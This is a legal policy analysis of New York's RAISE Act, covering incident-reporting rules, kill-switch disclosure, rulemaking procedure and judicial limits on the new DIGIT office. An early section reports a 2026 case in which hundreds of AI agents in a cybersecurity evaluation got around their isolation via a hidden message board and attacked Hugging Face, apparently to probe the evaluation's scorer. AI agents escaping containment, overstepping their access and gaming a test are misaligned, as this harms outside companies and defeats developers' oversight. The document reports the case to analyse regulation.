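The Act's history complicates a rule requiring reports of near misses. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that the broader definition in the earlier version covered known or suspected events that only increased the risk of critical harm, including control failures and autonomous behaviour by a model. A developer would argue that the legislature considered near misses and decided to drop them.

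An event in July 2026 shows how much the change matters. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack that had taken place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that a swarm of its AI agents was probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack.

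Suppose that the RAISE Act had been in force, that the agents ran on a model above the computing threshold and that the model operated at least partly in New York. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the intrusion met one of the four definitions of a critical safety incident.

Two of them require death or bodily injury, so losing control of hundreds of agents would not be enough by itself. Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is a type of conduct this category covers, but the harm would also have to reach the Act's threshold for casualties or property damage. Property includes intangible property, so damage to data could count, but a fall in the value of a company's shares could not.

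That leaves deception of the developer, where the answer is much closer. The state would have to show each of the following:

- *The model used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring.* The message board is strong evidence that the agents got around their isolation. It is weaker evidence of deception, which would be easier to show if they had hidden the board or misled the systems monitoring them. Deceiving Hugging Face would not count.
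- *This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior".* The agents were in an evaluation, but a cybersecurity test is designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the company running it. The exception therefore probably doesn't apply. OpenAI could answer that a test of breaking into systems will predictably lead some agents to evade controls as well.
- *The episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk.* An attack by about 700 agents on a real company is good evidence of this. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This suggests that they weren't trying to cause mass harm, but the definition doesn't depend on motive, and it is hardly reassuring if an ordinary test can lead to such an attack.

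The intrusion was therefore arguably, but not clearly, reportable. Much depends on whether the agents concealed what they were doing from OpenAI. A cautious company would have filed a report, but one that didn't would have had a respectable legal argument. The case for reporting would have been far stronger under New York's earlier definition, because a control failure that increased the risk of critical harm was enough. The same question arose in California, whose law was already in force in July and defines these incidents in nearly the same way. Incident reports there are confidential, so the lack of a public filing would not show whether a report had been made.

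If the intrusion was reportable, New York's reporting period would have started no later than 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. The report would have been due by 23 July, about a month before METR published its findings on 26 August. Hugging Face could also have filed a report as a member of the public. DIGIT has to review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

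DIGIT could use a rule to learn about similar events without changing the definition of a critical safety incident, most safely through the existing internal-use summaries. A large developer's framework must already cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. The Act doesn't define internal use, so a rule could specify that it includes running an evaluation. The rule could also require each summary to describe any case in which a model got around the developer's controls. This would implement an existing duty, and the summaries are already exempt from public-records requests.

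But it would be slow, because under the schedule in DFS's current guidance, the state might not learn of an event in early July until 30 October. The Act also requires only a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, so a developer that made no assessment might have nothing to submit. DIGIT would then have to rely on the framework, which must describe how the developer assesses such risks.

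A separate report would be faster. DIGIT could require one whenever a frontier model gained unauthorised access to computer systems outside its developer's control, even if no one was hurt. It would have to give this event its own name and deadline. A developer would object that the rule merely restores, under a new name, what the legislature removed. DIGIT's best answer is that the Act that narrowed the list of events reportable within 72 hours also left room for additional reporting. That answer is more persuasive if the new report differs from the 72-hour report, for instance a short notice due after 30 days. A rule that reused the 72-hour deadline and the same form would look like an attempt to rewrite the definition.

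DIGIT would also have to keep the reporting trigger narrow. If developers had to report every instance of a model disobeying an instruction in testing, the serious cases would be hard to find among the trivial ones.

### Evaluation results and audits

The Act doesn't specify how detailed the summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in a large developer's transparency report must be. A statement that a model "did not provide significant help" with a biological weapon means little if the reader doesn't know whether its safeguards were switched on, which tools it had or how many attempts the testers made. A rule could require the summary to include these details, which would be a fairly ordinary use of the power to implement the Act. The information would be in the transparency report, so the right to redact would apply. A developer that kept proper records would have little extra work.

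Requiring publication of the full results would go further. A developer could argue that the legislature asked for summaries, not full results. Publishing full results might also help someone misuse the model, and compulsory publication is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than a confidential filing. DIGIT could ask developers to submit the results privately, but the Act's public-records exemption might not cover them.

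Evaluations completed after release are a more promising subject for a rule. The transparency report is due by deployment, and the Act doesn't require a developer to update it when later tests give worse results. Without requiring any new tests, DIGIT could require a short supplement whenever later evidence materially changed a published conclusion about catastrophic risk.

A compulsory audit, by contrast, is a duty to act, because the company would have to hire an auditor and give it access to staff and records. DIGIT could, however, ask whether a developer had commissioned an audit and require a copy of any report. This might discourage companies from commissioning voluntary audits, but it would have less effect on audits that another state requires. Once the Illinois audit requirement applies in 2028, large developers covered by both laws will have reports that New York could ask to see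 at little extra cost.

### Approval before release and the "kill switch"

A rule requiring developers to get DIGIT's approval before releasing a model would restrict release rather than require reporting. DIGIT couldn't impose it through the registration system either, because the Act doesn't make registration conditional on DIGIT approving a developer's safety measures.

New York's power to require advance notice of a release is less clear. The statute lets a developer publish its transparency report when it deploys the model, so a rule requiring publication two weeks earlier would contradict the statute. A rule requiring the developer to tell DIGIT confidentially about a planned release would be easier to defend, provided the developer could still release the model whenever it liked. Adding a fixed waiting period after the notice would turn the rule into a duty to delay.

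The "kill switch" raises the same problem. Governor Hochul said at a press conference on 21 September 2026 that the state could investigate safeguards of this kind (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). California's governor has also proposed kill switches. The idea is not yet clearly defined. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) describes a means for either AI companies or the government to turn off a model in an emergency, while Infobae's account of the announcement describes mechanisms for isolating a model as well as shutting it down.

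These descriptions leave open who would decide to use the switch. A state could require a company to keep the technical means of shutting down its model but let the company decide when to use them. It could also require the company to use them in defined circumstances. It could let an official order a shutdown or, more drastically, carry one out directly. A federal bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran takes the least intrusive of these approaches. Spangler reports that it would require developers to "maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a covered system.

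Even that is a duty to build and maintain something, so DIGIT couldn't impose it under section 1429. But it could require developers to disclose whether they have such a capability, when they last tested it, who can order a shutdown and how long one takes. It could also ask which copies of the model a shutdown would reach. A developer that has released a model's weights for anyone to download, for example, can stop its own service but can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

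A shutdown requirement would need a new statute, and the answers might help legislators decide whether the requirement is worth imposing and how to word it. DIGIT could recommend it in its annual report, but Hochul and the legislature don't have to wait for the report.

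## How is a rule made, and when is guidance enough?

DIGIT could require a post-incident report, or impose any other new duty, only by following the State Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how New York's agencies make rules. A rule proposed in mid-December 2026 could take effect on 3 March 2027 at the earliest, and early July is more realistic if developers object. Guidance needs no waiting period, and DFS has relied on it so far. But guidance can only explain the law, and DFS's 30-day deadline for internal-use summaries may do more than that.

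### From proposal to effect

The agency first publishes a notice in the State Register, the state's weekly bulletin of agency rules. According to the New York State Senate's *Rule making procedure* (2020), the notice must appear at least 60 days before the agency adopts the rule, and the public must have at least 60 days to comment. The agency must hold a public hearing only if another statute requires one, and the RAISE Act does not.

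The notice must cite the section that gives the agency its power and include the proposed rule. If the rule exceeds 2,000 words, the agency can instead print a summary and post the full text online. The notice comes with a regulatory impact statement, which includes the agency's cost estimates, and separate analyses of the effects on small businesses and rural areas. DIGIT's rural analysis would presumably be short, but its small-business analysis might not be. New York counts a business as small if it is resident in the state, is independently owned and has no more than 100 employees, according to the New York State Senate's *Definitions*. A start-up of that size could conceivably train a frontier model, so a rule that covered small frontier developers might have to account for such a company.

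DIGIT must send the same papers to the governor, the leaders of the two houses and a commission that reviews administrative regulations. A similar provision, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the agency to notify the legislature at least 60 days before it adopts a rule. That period can run at the same time as the public one, so it need not add delay.

Legislators can comment like anyone else, and the agency has to summarise and analyse their comments. If DIGIT relied on the disputed "may consider" sentence, the Act's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, could explain what they meant by it. Their explanation would be on the record, though a court would probably give it little weight because it was written after the law passed.

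The agency must then publish an assessment of the comments, covering the issues raised, the significant alternatives suggested, and its reasons for rejecting any of those alternatives. If a developer estimated the cost of a new report at far more than DIGIT had, DIGIT would have to address the difference.

The agency may also change the text in response to comments. A change that materially alters the rule's purpose, meaning or effect is a "substantial revision", and the agency must publish the new version and take comments for at least 45 more days. Shortening the deadline for a post-incident report from 30 days to 10 would surely count, but clarifying a term would not.

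Once the text is final, the agency files it with the secretary of state and publishes a notice of adoption. Under the New York State Senate's *Filing; effective date*, the rule ordinarily takes effect when that notice appears in the Register, unless the rule or a statute sets a later date. Publication takes about two weeks. The rule in the Department of Civil Service's *Jurisdictional Classification* (2015), for instance, was filed on 13 October and took effect on 28 October. A developer then has four months to challenge the rule on the ground that the agency did not follow the procedure.

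A proposed rule expires 365 days after publication, or after the last hearing if there was one. A revised notice in the final 90 days extends the deadline by 90 days. The secretary of state must reject a rule whose proposal has expired.

Agencies' agendas summarise the rules they are planning, but developers cannot rely on them for earlier warning. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. State Administrative Procedure Act Law Section 202-D*, an agency may adopt a rule that never appeared in its agenda.

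If a rule requires companies to submit a written plan or keep one for inspection, the agency must prepare a model plan when any of them asks for one. For example, if a rule required plans for sharing incident information, DIGIT would have to show, on request, what an adequate plan contains. It could also extend the filing deadline by up to 90 days while companies adapted the model.

### A rule proposed in December 2026

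Suppose DIGIT's proposal appears in the Register on Wednesday 16 December 2026. The table gives the legal minimum and two more realistic schedules, allowing 15 days between each filing and its publication.

| Step | Legal minimum | Minor rule, few comments | Disputed rule, one substantial revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal published | 16 December 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 16 December 2026 |
| Comments close | 14 February 2027 | 14 February 2027 | 14 February 2027 |
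| Revised text published | None | None | 14 April 2027 |
| Comments on revised text close | None | None | 29 May 2027 |
| Adopted rule filed | 16 February 2027 | 16 March 2027 | 22 June 2027 |
| Rule takes effect | 3 March 2027 | 31 March 2027 | 7 July 2027 |

The legal minimum leaves DIGIT one working day to assess the comments, because 15 February is a public holiday. The second schedule allows a month, which should be enough for a technical rule such as a filing date. The third allows about six weeks to read the comments and redraft, then just over three weeks for the second round. Developers would almost certainly have a lot to say about a rule on post-incident reports, so July is a better estimate than March for such a rule.

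Section 1429 takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a developer could argue that DIGIT had no power to propose a rule in December, even though it would not adopt the rule until after that date. DIGIT could avoid the argument by waiting for the Register of 6 January, which would delay every date in the table by three weeks.

The table also leaves out the time it takes to write a proposal. DFS formally proposed its "buy now, pay later" rule a year after asking the public for information. If DIGIT asked for information in December 2026 and took as long, it would publish its proposal in December 2027, and the rule would follow in 2028.

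### Emergency and consensus rules

An agency can skip the notice period if it finds that it must adopt a rule immediately to preserve public health, safety or general welfare, and that waiting would be contrary to the public interest. The rule can take effect as soon as it is filed. The agency must publish specific reasons, including what caused the need, how long it is likely to last and why the public should get less than the usual time to comment.

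An emergency rule lasts for up to 90 days, and the agency can readopt it for up to 60 days at a time. The agency must submit an ordinary proposal before the first readoption and an assessment of public comments with each later one. If DIGIT filed an emergency rule on 4 January 2027 and readopted it on the last day each time, the rule could run until 4 April, then 3 June, and then 2 August. Even the disputed rule in the table would be in force by then.

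An attack like the one on Hugging Face might justify this. If DIGIT had evidence that other developers were running similar evaluations with similar weaknesses, it could plausibly argue that it needed reports of containment failures immediately. It would struggle to argue the same for routine quarterly filings, because the state had nine months to prepare for those after Hochul signed the final text.

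A consensus rule requires less paperwork. If the agency expects nobody to object, for example because the rule makes a technical change, it can leave out the impact statement and the other analyses. The notice period still applies. If even one comment contains an objection, the agency must withdraw the proposal and start again with a full one. That is a serious risk for a regulator whose rules both AI companies and their critics will read closely.

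### What DIGIT has done so far

Work on the Act began before DIGIT had any full-time staff. WRFA reported that soon after signing it, Hochul brought together DFS, the state's technology office and its homeland security and emergency services division to prepare. According to Spangler, on 21 September 2026 she announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. Hochul's office said more full-time staff would join in the following weeks and months.

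The office's eventual size is unclear. Finance.ua, which reported the $10.4 million budget, noted that the administration had not given a final headcount. DIGIT will also have other work. A July 2026 release from the governor, carried in EIN Presswire's *Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, describes it as a central body for digital safety that will focus first on large frontier developers. Rulemaking takes a good deal of legal work, including preparing cost estimates and answering comments, so starting with a portal and guidance is unsurprising for a new office.

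The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. The state can act against those that don't, but a spokeswoman gave no details of how, Infobae reported. The public should be able to see easily who has registered, because section 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, requires the office to publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements.

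There is no sign yet of a proposed, emergency or adopted RAISE Act rule. The National Law Review's compliance guide, published after 17 November 2026, mentions none, and neither does Infobae's account of the portal. This evidence is indirect, because either could have missed a notice. The State Register is the authoritative record.

### Where guidance stops

The State Administrative Procedure Act defines a rule by what it does, so an agency cannot avoid rulemaking procedure by calling a requirement "guidance" or putting it on a web page. A rule is a statement of general applicability that implements or applies law, or that prescribes a fee or an agency's "procedure or practice requirements". The definition excludes forms and instructions, an agency's interpretations of the law, and "statements of general policy which in themselves have no legal effect".

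One way to apply this is to ask whether the company would have broken the law if the agency had never published the statement. If so, the statement only explains an existing duty. If not, the statement has added a duty, and the agency needs a rule.

Guidance is clearly enough for DFS's registration deadline, because DFS is only telling companies about a requirement already in the Act, which makes a current disclosure statement compulsory from 1 January 2027.

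DFS instructs developers that the 24-hour emergency warning does not replace the 72-hour report to the state. In the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72-hour duty is "subject to" the paragraph containing the 24-hour duty, so a developer could argue that in an emergency the faster warning is enough. DFS's reading is more convincing, because the warning may go to the police, and DIGIT cannot review an incident that nobody has reported to it. But guidance cannot create a duty that is not in the Act, so a developer that skips the second report breaks the law only if DFS has read the Act correctly.

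The disclosure statement is harder to classify. If DIGIT added a compulsory question about models in training, backed by the daily penalty for failing to file, the form would have a legal effect and would look like a rule. The state would answer that the legislature told the office to prescribe the form without mentioning regulations, which it did mention in the provision on federal standards. This defence is reasonable for ordinary registration details but much weaker for questions about safety.

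DIGIT probably needs a rule for the formula that divides its costs among large developers. The definition of a rule includes a general statement that prescribes a fee paid to an agency. It excludes assessments that one agency charges another, which suggests that an assessment on private companies can count as a fee. It also excludes fees set by statute, but the Act does not specify the formula.

If an agency puts a binding requirement in guidance, the requirement should have no force. A rule ordinarily cannot take effect until the agency has proposed it, then filed it and published a notice of adoption. A company could raise this in its defence if accused of breaking the requirement, or challenge the requirement in court beforehand. The four-month limit on procedural challenges runs from a rule's effective date, which is hard to apply to a rule that never validly took effect, so a cautious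 company would count from the day the agency issued the guidance.

The agency could fix the mistake by adopting the same requirement through the proper procedure, if the statute gave it the power. In the meantime, companies would still have to obey the statute. Many would probably follow the guidance too, because arguing with a new regulator over a small point is rarely worth the trouble.

The New York State Senate's *Guidance documents; availability to public* (2014) requires each agency to publish in the Register, at least once a year, a list of the guidance documents it relies on. Agencies must also review these documents at least every five years and get feedback from regulated companies and affected members of the public, according to FindLaw's *Guidance documents; availability to public*. Companies can object to a rule before it takes effect, but they may have to follow a questionable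 instruction in guidance for years before the agency reviews it.

### The 30-day deadline for internal-use summaries

The Act requires internal-use summaries "every three months" unless the office agrees to another schedule. According to the National Law Review, DFS's guidance adds that the periods are calendar quarters and that each summary is due within 30 days after the quarter ends.

DFS could defend this as an interpretation of the Act. Filing "every three months" requires some kind of calendar, quarters are the obvious choice, and companies need time after each quarter ends to write the summary. The choice of calendar quarters can pass as interpretation, but the 30-day limit adds a requirement that is not in the Act. Suppose a developer filed 45 days after the end of each quarter in 2027, on 15 May, 14 August, 14 November and 14 February 2028. DIGIT would receive a summary every three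 months, as the Act requires, but each would be 15 days late under the guidance.

DFS might instead call the deadline part of its filing instructions. The Act requires the office to set up a confidential mechanism for the summaries, and a filing system may well need opening and closing dates. This argument is strongest if the words "no legal effect" limit only the last item in the list of exclusions, "statements of general policy", so that all forms and instructions are exempt. But an agency could then impose almost any duty by printing it on a form, so the words more likely apply to the whole list. A filing deadline is also a natural example of the "procedure or practice requirements" that the definition of a rule expressly includes.

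So whether guidance is enough depends on how DFS uses the deadline. If it recommends 30 days but accepts a later summary that still satisfies the Act, guidance is enough. If it treats a summary filed on day 31 as a violation, it has made a rule without following the procedure. The National Law Review's statement that the guidance "specifies" the deadline could describe either case. The Attorney General could not win a fine against the developer that files on day 45 by relying on the guidance alone, because she would have to show that the developer broke the Act.

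The first deadline is also unclear. Read literally, the guidance could require a summary for the last quarter of 2026 by 30 January 2027, although the Act was not in force during that quarter. The more sensible reading is that the first summary covers January to March 2027 and is due on 30 April. But a strict reading of the statute might require it by 1 April, three months after 1 January.

This extra time is one reason to doubt that any company will challenge the deadline. A company that needs longer can also ask for a different schedule. If the office refuses, the company is still bound only by the Act's "every three months" requirement.

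DIGIT has two easy ways to give the deadline a firmer legal basis. It could agree a schedule with each large developer that requests one, which needs no rule. Or it could propose a one-sentence rule under its power to implement the Act, perhaps as a consensus rule. If the proposal were published on 6 January 2027 and nobody objected, DIGIT could take a month after the comment period to finish the rule and still have it in force on 21 April, nine days before the first summaries are due.

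## Where would a court stop the regulator?

A New York court would almost certainly let DIGIT collect copies of developers' frameworks, but it might block a rule requiring developers to publish detailed evaluation results. The most important limit, from a 1987 case about a smoking ban, *Boreali v. Axelrod*, is that agencies may not make policy choices that belong to the legislature. A court can also strike down a rule for being vague or irrational, even if the agency followed every required procedure. Rules that require publication can also be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak.

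If "may consider" in section 1429 permits only study, a court could strike down a new duty without ruling on any of these limits.

### The smoking case and its four considerations

In 1975 New York's legislature restricted smoking in libraries, museums, theatres and public transport. Legislators introduced about 40 further bills on the subject, but none passed both houses. In February 1987 the state's Public Health Council adopted a much wider ban, covering schools, hospitals, shops, banks, taxis and many workplaces. It relied on a statute that let it deal with any matter affecting public health.

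In an opinion by Judge Titone, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that the Council had exceeded its authority. The statute was a valid delegation, but the Council had used it to decide for itself how to balance nonsmokers' health against the interests of smokers and businesses. In *Matter of NYC C.L.A.S.H., Inc* (2016), the court called *Boreali* the "touchstone" for such disputes and upheld a state agency's smoking ban in outdoor areas that the agency managed.

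Titone relied on four considerations, none of which was enough alone. Two possible DIGIT rules illustrate how they apply. A modest rule would require large developers to send DIGIT a copy of each framework they publish. An ambitious rule would require them to publish the full results of every catastrophic-risk evaluation, including scores, testing conditions and the number of attempts.

The Council's exemptions counted heavily against it. It had excused bars, conventions and small restaurants, and it offered waivers to businesses that could show financial hardship. None of these exceptions was based on health, so the court concluded that the Council was weighing health against economic cost without guidance from the legislature. The framework rule involves no comparable choice, because the document is already public and costs almost nothing to send. The evaluation rule would require DIGIT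 to weigh the public's interest in knowing how dangerous a model is against trade secrets and the risk of helping someone misuse the model.

The Act's redaction clause gives DIGIT some legislative guidance on that balance. If DIGIT went beyond that guidance and excused large developers that were losing money, it would repeat the Council's mistake.

Titone also objected that the Council had written its code on a "clean slate" rather than filling in the details of an existing policy. DIGIT has far more to work from, because section 1429 names sending frameworks as an example and the Act already requires summaries of evaluation results. A developer could argue that the legislature wanted only summaries. Opponents of the smoking ban similarly argued that the short list of places in the 1975 law ruled out a longer one, but the court rejected this because the law and the ban had the same objective.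 DIGIT's position is stronger in one respect, because the Act that requires summaries also contemplates additional publication.

The 40 failed bills were evidence that elected representatives had tried and failed to settle the question. The legislature has not deadlocked in this way over frameworks, because both houses passed a similar filing duty in the June 2025 bill, although the amendment later left the matter to DIGIT. A developer challenging the evaluation rule would need to find a history of failed proposals to publish test results. It could find such a history more easily if DIGIT tried to control the release of models, because the legislature removed the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk.

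Expertise is the one consideration on which the ambitious rule could do better than the modest one. The court thought the Council's code was simple and took no special knowledge of health to draft. Requiring a copy of a document takes no technical knowledge either, though that hardly matters for so small a rule. But technical knowledge is needed to decide which test conditions a reader must know to interpret a score. DIGIT would help its case by showing that people with that knowledge, perhaps at the Binghamton research centre, had worked on the rule.

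The framework rule therefore passes easily. The evaluation rule probably passes too if DIGIT ties it closely to the summaries and includes the statutory redactions, but a court could reasonably disagree.

### Sugary drinks and calorie counts

In 2012 New York City's Board of Health banned restaurants and similar businesses from selling sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 fluid ounces. Convenience stores and supermarkets were exempt because a state department regulated them. The Court of Appeals struck down the rule in 2014 in *Matter of New York Statewide Coalition of Hispanic Chambers of Commerce*. Judge Pigott explained that the Board had chosen between health, business profits and people's freedom to decide what they drink, without legislation on sugary drinks to guide it.

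The opinion nevertheless makes *Boreali* less of a threat to ordinary regulation. An agency may weigh costs and benefits, and would be acting irrationally if it didn't. So a developer couldn't defeat a DIGIT rule merely by pointing to the cost estimates DIGIT has to publish. The four considerations also overlap, and a court does not treat them as a checklist.

Pigott also wrote, more usefully for DIGIT, that an agency would probably not be making policy in this sense if it required posted warnings, such as calorie counts on menus. Disclosure leaves people free to make their own choices and often costs little. The passage was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind later courts, and publishing full evaluation results could cost a developer much more than posting calorie counts costs a restaurant. Still, the passage suggests that a court would more readily accept a disclosure rule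 than a restriction on what companies could sell.

Judge Abdus-Salaam joined the opinion but wrote separately to stress that it was narrow. She noted that the drinks rule affected a large part of the city's population and involved a judgment about voluntary consumer behaviour. A reporting rule for AI developers would apply to only a handful of companies and would not involve a judgment about consumer behaviour.

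### How close the rule must be to the statute

In the next case, an agency started with a legitimate aim but extended its rule beyond it. After press reports of high salaries at health care organisations that received public money, Governor Andrew Cuomo ordered state agencies to limit how providers spent that money. The Department of Health responded with two "hard caps". Providers could spend no more than 15 percent of their state funding on administration, once the limit was fully phased in, and no more than $199,000 of it on any one executive's pay. A "soft cap" went further, penalising providers that paid an executive more than $199,000 from any source, including private money, unless they met conditions on comparable pay and board approval.

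In *Matter of LeadingAge N.Y., Inc. v Shah* (2018), the court upheld the hard caps and struck down the soft cap. Chief Judge DiFiore reasoned that the legislature had told the department to spend state health funds efficiently, and the hard caps served that goal. No statute mentioned executive pay, but an agency doesn't need specific permission for each method it uses to pursue the legislature's goal. The soft cap's connection to state funds was too indirect, because a provider that paid its director generously from private income was not necessarily wasting public money.

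DIGIT would face the same problem if it moved away from frontier models, because the Act concerns catastrophic risk from models above the computing threshold. A rule requiring safety reports on a company's smaller models would resemble the soft cap, since DIGIT would be using its power over one part of the business to regulate another. A rule requiring developers to publish how much electricity their data centres use would resemble it too. This information might be valuable, and publishing it would increase transparency, but it has little to do with the Act's purpose.

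The decision also helps DIGIT in three ways. First, it supports a fairly generous reading of the power to implement the Act, because a rule can advance the legislature's policy without appearing in the statute. Second, DiFiore found that a single unsuccessful bill did not compare to the long legislative deadlock over smoking. Third, the court upheld the hard caps even though the governor had prompted them, so Hochul's interest in a DIGIT rule would not by itself make the rule improper.

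Exceptions have to serve the statute's purpose too. The court accepted that the department could waive the hard cap when applying it would reduce the quality or availability of care. It was less persuaded by the soft cap's exception for salaries approved by a board with two independent directors, because such approval doesn't necessarily improve care. DIGIT could safely let a developer withhold a result that would help someone build a weapon, but an exception for any result the developer's board preferred to keep private would be much harder to defend.

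The court in *LeadingAge* left part of the regulation standing, but another court might not. In *Boreali*, the Council's rules had a clause meant to save the rest if one part failed, but Titone refused to apply it because the Council had designed the rules as a single compromise. The severability clause in the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act protects the Act but does not mention rules made under it. DIGIT would be safer adopting a framework rule and an evaluation rule separately, so that a court striking down the second would not endanger the first.

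### When DFS itself was sued

DFS has won two cases over regulations similar to those DIGIT might issue. The older case concerned a 2010 regulation that required insurance agents and brokers to tell customers about their role in a sale and whether an insurer was paying them. Brokers argued that the department had exceeded its authority, but a state appeals court upheld the regulation, according to Business Insurance's *NY insurance brokers must disclose source of compensation* (2012). In its opinion, *Matter of Sullivan Fin. Group, Inc. v Wrynn*, the court said that the insurance regulator may make rules that go beyond the text of the Insurance Law if they are consistent with its wording and purposes.

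The second case reached the Court of Appeals. In 2018 DFS required people selling life insurance and annuities to act in the customer's best interest when they recommended a product. A trade association and an insurance business claimed that the regulation was unconstitutionally vague, that DFS had made policy reserved for the legislature, and that it had broken the State Administrative Procedure Act. A mid-level appeals court agreed unanimously that the regulation was vague. The Court of Appeals reversed that decision and rejected the other claims, also without dissent, in *Matter of Independent Ins. Agents & Brokers of N.Y., Inc.* (Singas, 2022).

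Under *Boreali*, it mattered that the legislature had told DFS to encourage honesty and transparency in financial services and let it set professional standards for people who sell insurance. The regulation filled in the details. The legislature had not tried and failed to pass a bill on the subject, and DFS had years of experience with an earlier version of the rule. DIGIT can cite a similarly clear statutory purpose, but it has no comparable record of regulating AI companies.

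A regulation is unconstitutionally vague if it doesn't give an ordinary person fair notice of what it prohibits, or if it lacks a clear standard for officials to enforce. A company that sues before anyone has enforced the rule must show that it is vague in all its applications, which is particularly hard. Singas found that the regulation used familiar legal terms, such as what a customer could "reasonably" interpret as advice. She saw no defect in the lack of precise definitions for "materiality" and "complexity", since DFS had deliberately left them open to allow for different customers and products.

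If DIGIT required developers to report "serious near misses" without defining the phrase, a challenge to the whole rule would probably fail, because the phrase clearly covers some events, such as a model breaking into another company's servers before staff stopped it. A developer fined for not reporting a failed attempt to break in would have a better case, because it could argue that it had no fair notice that the rule covered attempts. DIGIT could prevent many such challenges by listing the events developers must report.

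Courts apply the vagueness test less strictly to economic regulation and more strictly to rules that may interfere with speech. DIGIT should therefore define its terms more carefully in a rule requiring publication than in one requiring confidential reporting.

Developers are also unlikely to win by disputing DIGIT's cost estimates. DFS predicted that the insurance regulation would impose minimal costs and dismissed an industry estimate of $5 million to $10 million as inflated, but gave no dollar figure of its own. The court accepted this because DFS had considered the costs and explained why companies could adapt their existing procedures.

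### Irrational rules and deference to the agency

Even a rule within DIGIT's power must have a rational basis, but this is a low bar. The challenger must show that the rule is so lacking in reason that it is "essentially arbitrary", as Singas put it, quoting an earlier case. The court doesn't decide whether a different rule would have been better. In *LeadingAge*, a task force's findings about excessive pay and New York's rapidly rising health spending were enough to justify the hard caps.

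DIGIT could justify requiring a report on containment failures by citing the Hugging Face intrusion. It would have more difficulty justifying a rule that required evaluation results only from developers who release their models' weights, if it didn't explain why it treated them differently. There might well be a good reason, since nobody can recall released weights, but DIGIT would need to give that reason when making the rule.

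New York judges give considerable weight to an agency's technical judgment, but they decide for themselves when the dispute is simply about what the legislature meant. The Court of Appeals drew this distinction in *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance Co.* (1980). The *Sullivan* opinion refers to the insurance regulator's "special competence and expertise" and quotes the rule that a regulation stands if it is rational and does not contradict the clear wording of a statute.

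DIGIT can therefore expect deference on how much detail a reader needs to understand a biological-weapons test, but little on the meaning of "may consider", because interpreting that phrase requires no knowledge of AI. On technical questions, DIGIT might also get less deference than DFS gets on insurance, at least at first, because judges defer to expertise and the office is new.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 US Supreme Court decision, does not control how New York courts review state agencies. It ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which federal judges accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court relied on the federal Administrative Procedure Act, which applies only to federal agencies. State courts have the final word on what state statutes mean, and they can decide how much weight to give a state agency's view.

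A developer could still cite *Loper Bright* as persuasive authority for judicial independence, but would gain little on section 1429 because New York judges already decide purely legal questions for themselves. The decision could matter indirectly if DIGIT designated a federal reporting standard as equivalent to the state's and the parties disagreed about what the federal standard required.

### Bringing a challenge

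A company usually challenges a state agency through an article 78 proceeding, named after part of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules. It files in the state's trial court, which is called the Supreme Court. Companies often also ask the court to declare the rule invalid, as the challengers did in the drinks and health care cases. Trade associations can sue as well, so an individual developer would not have to oppose its regulator publicly.

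A company normally has four months to sue after the agency's decision becomes final and binding. If the disputed rule took effect on 7 July 2027, as in the earlier timetable, a cautious developer would file by Monday 8 November, because the 7th is a Sunday. Courts may allow longer for a claim that a company couldn't have brought under article 78, but relying on this would be risky. A company that missed the deadline might still be able to challenge how the state applied the rule to it. In *LeadingAge*, the department itself suggested that some objections should wait until it had disciplined a particular provider.

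Filing a case does not automatically suspend the rule. A judge can suspend it, and the smoking ban was on hold throughout *Boreali*. Otherwise the developer has to comply or risk a fine while the case continues, which may take years. The insurance petitioners sued in November 2018 and got a final ruling in October 2022, long after the regulation had taken effect.

A developer with a First Amendment claim could go to federal court instead, but it probably couldn't raise its *Boreali* argument there. Under *Pennhurst State School & Hospital v. Halderman* (1984), federal courts generally can't order state officials to obey state law. Bringing both claims in state court would avoid splitting the case.

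### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A compelled-speech objection applies to the publication duties in the Act itself as much as to rules made under it, so better drafting by the legislature would not necessarily remove it. The objection's strength depends largely on how closely a court examines the law.

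*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) is the state's best precedent. Ohio required lawyers who advertised no-win, no-fee services to disclose that losing clients might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court upheld the requirement. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Ohio's interest was in preventing deception.

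The Court narrowed that approach in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice saying the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion was plainly a controversial subject. But it said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

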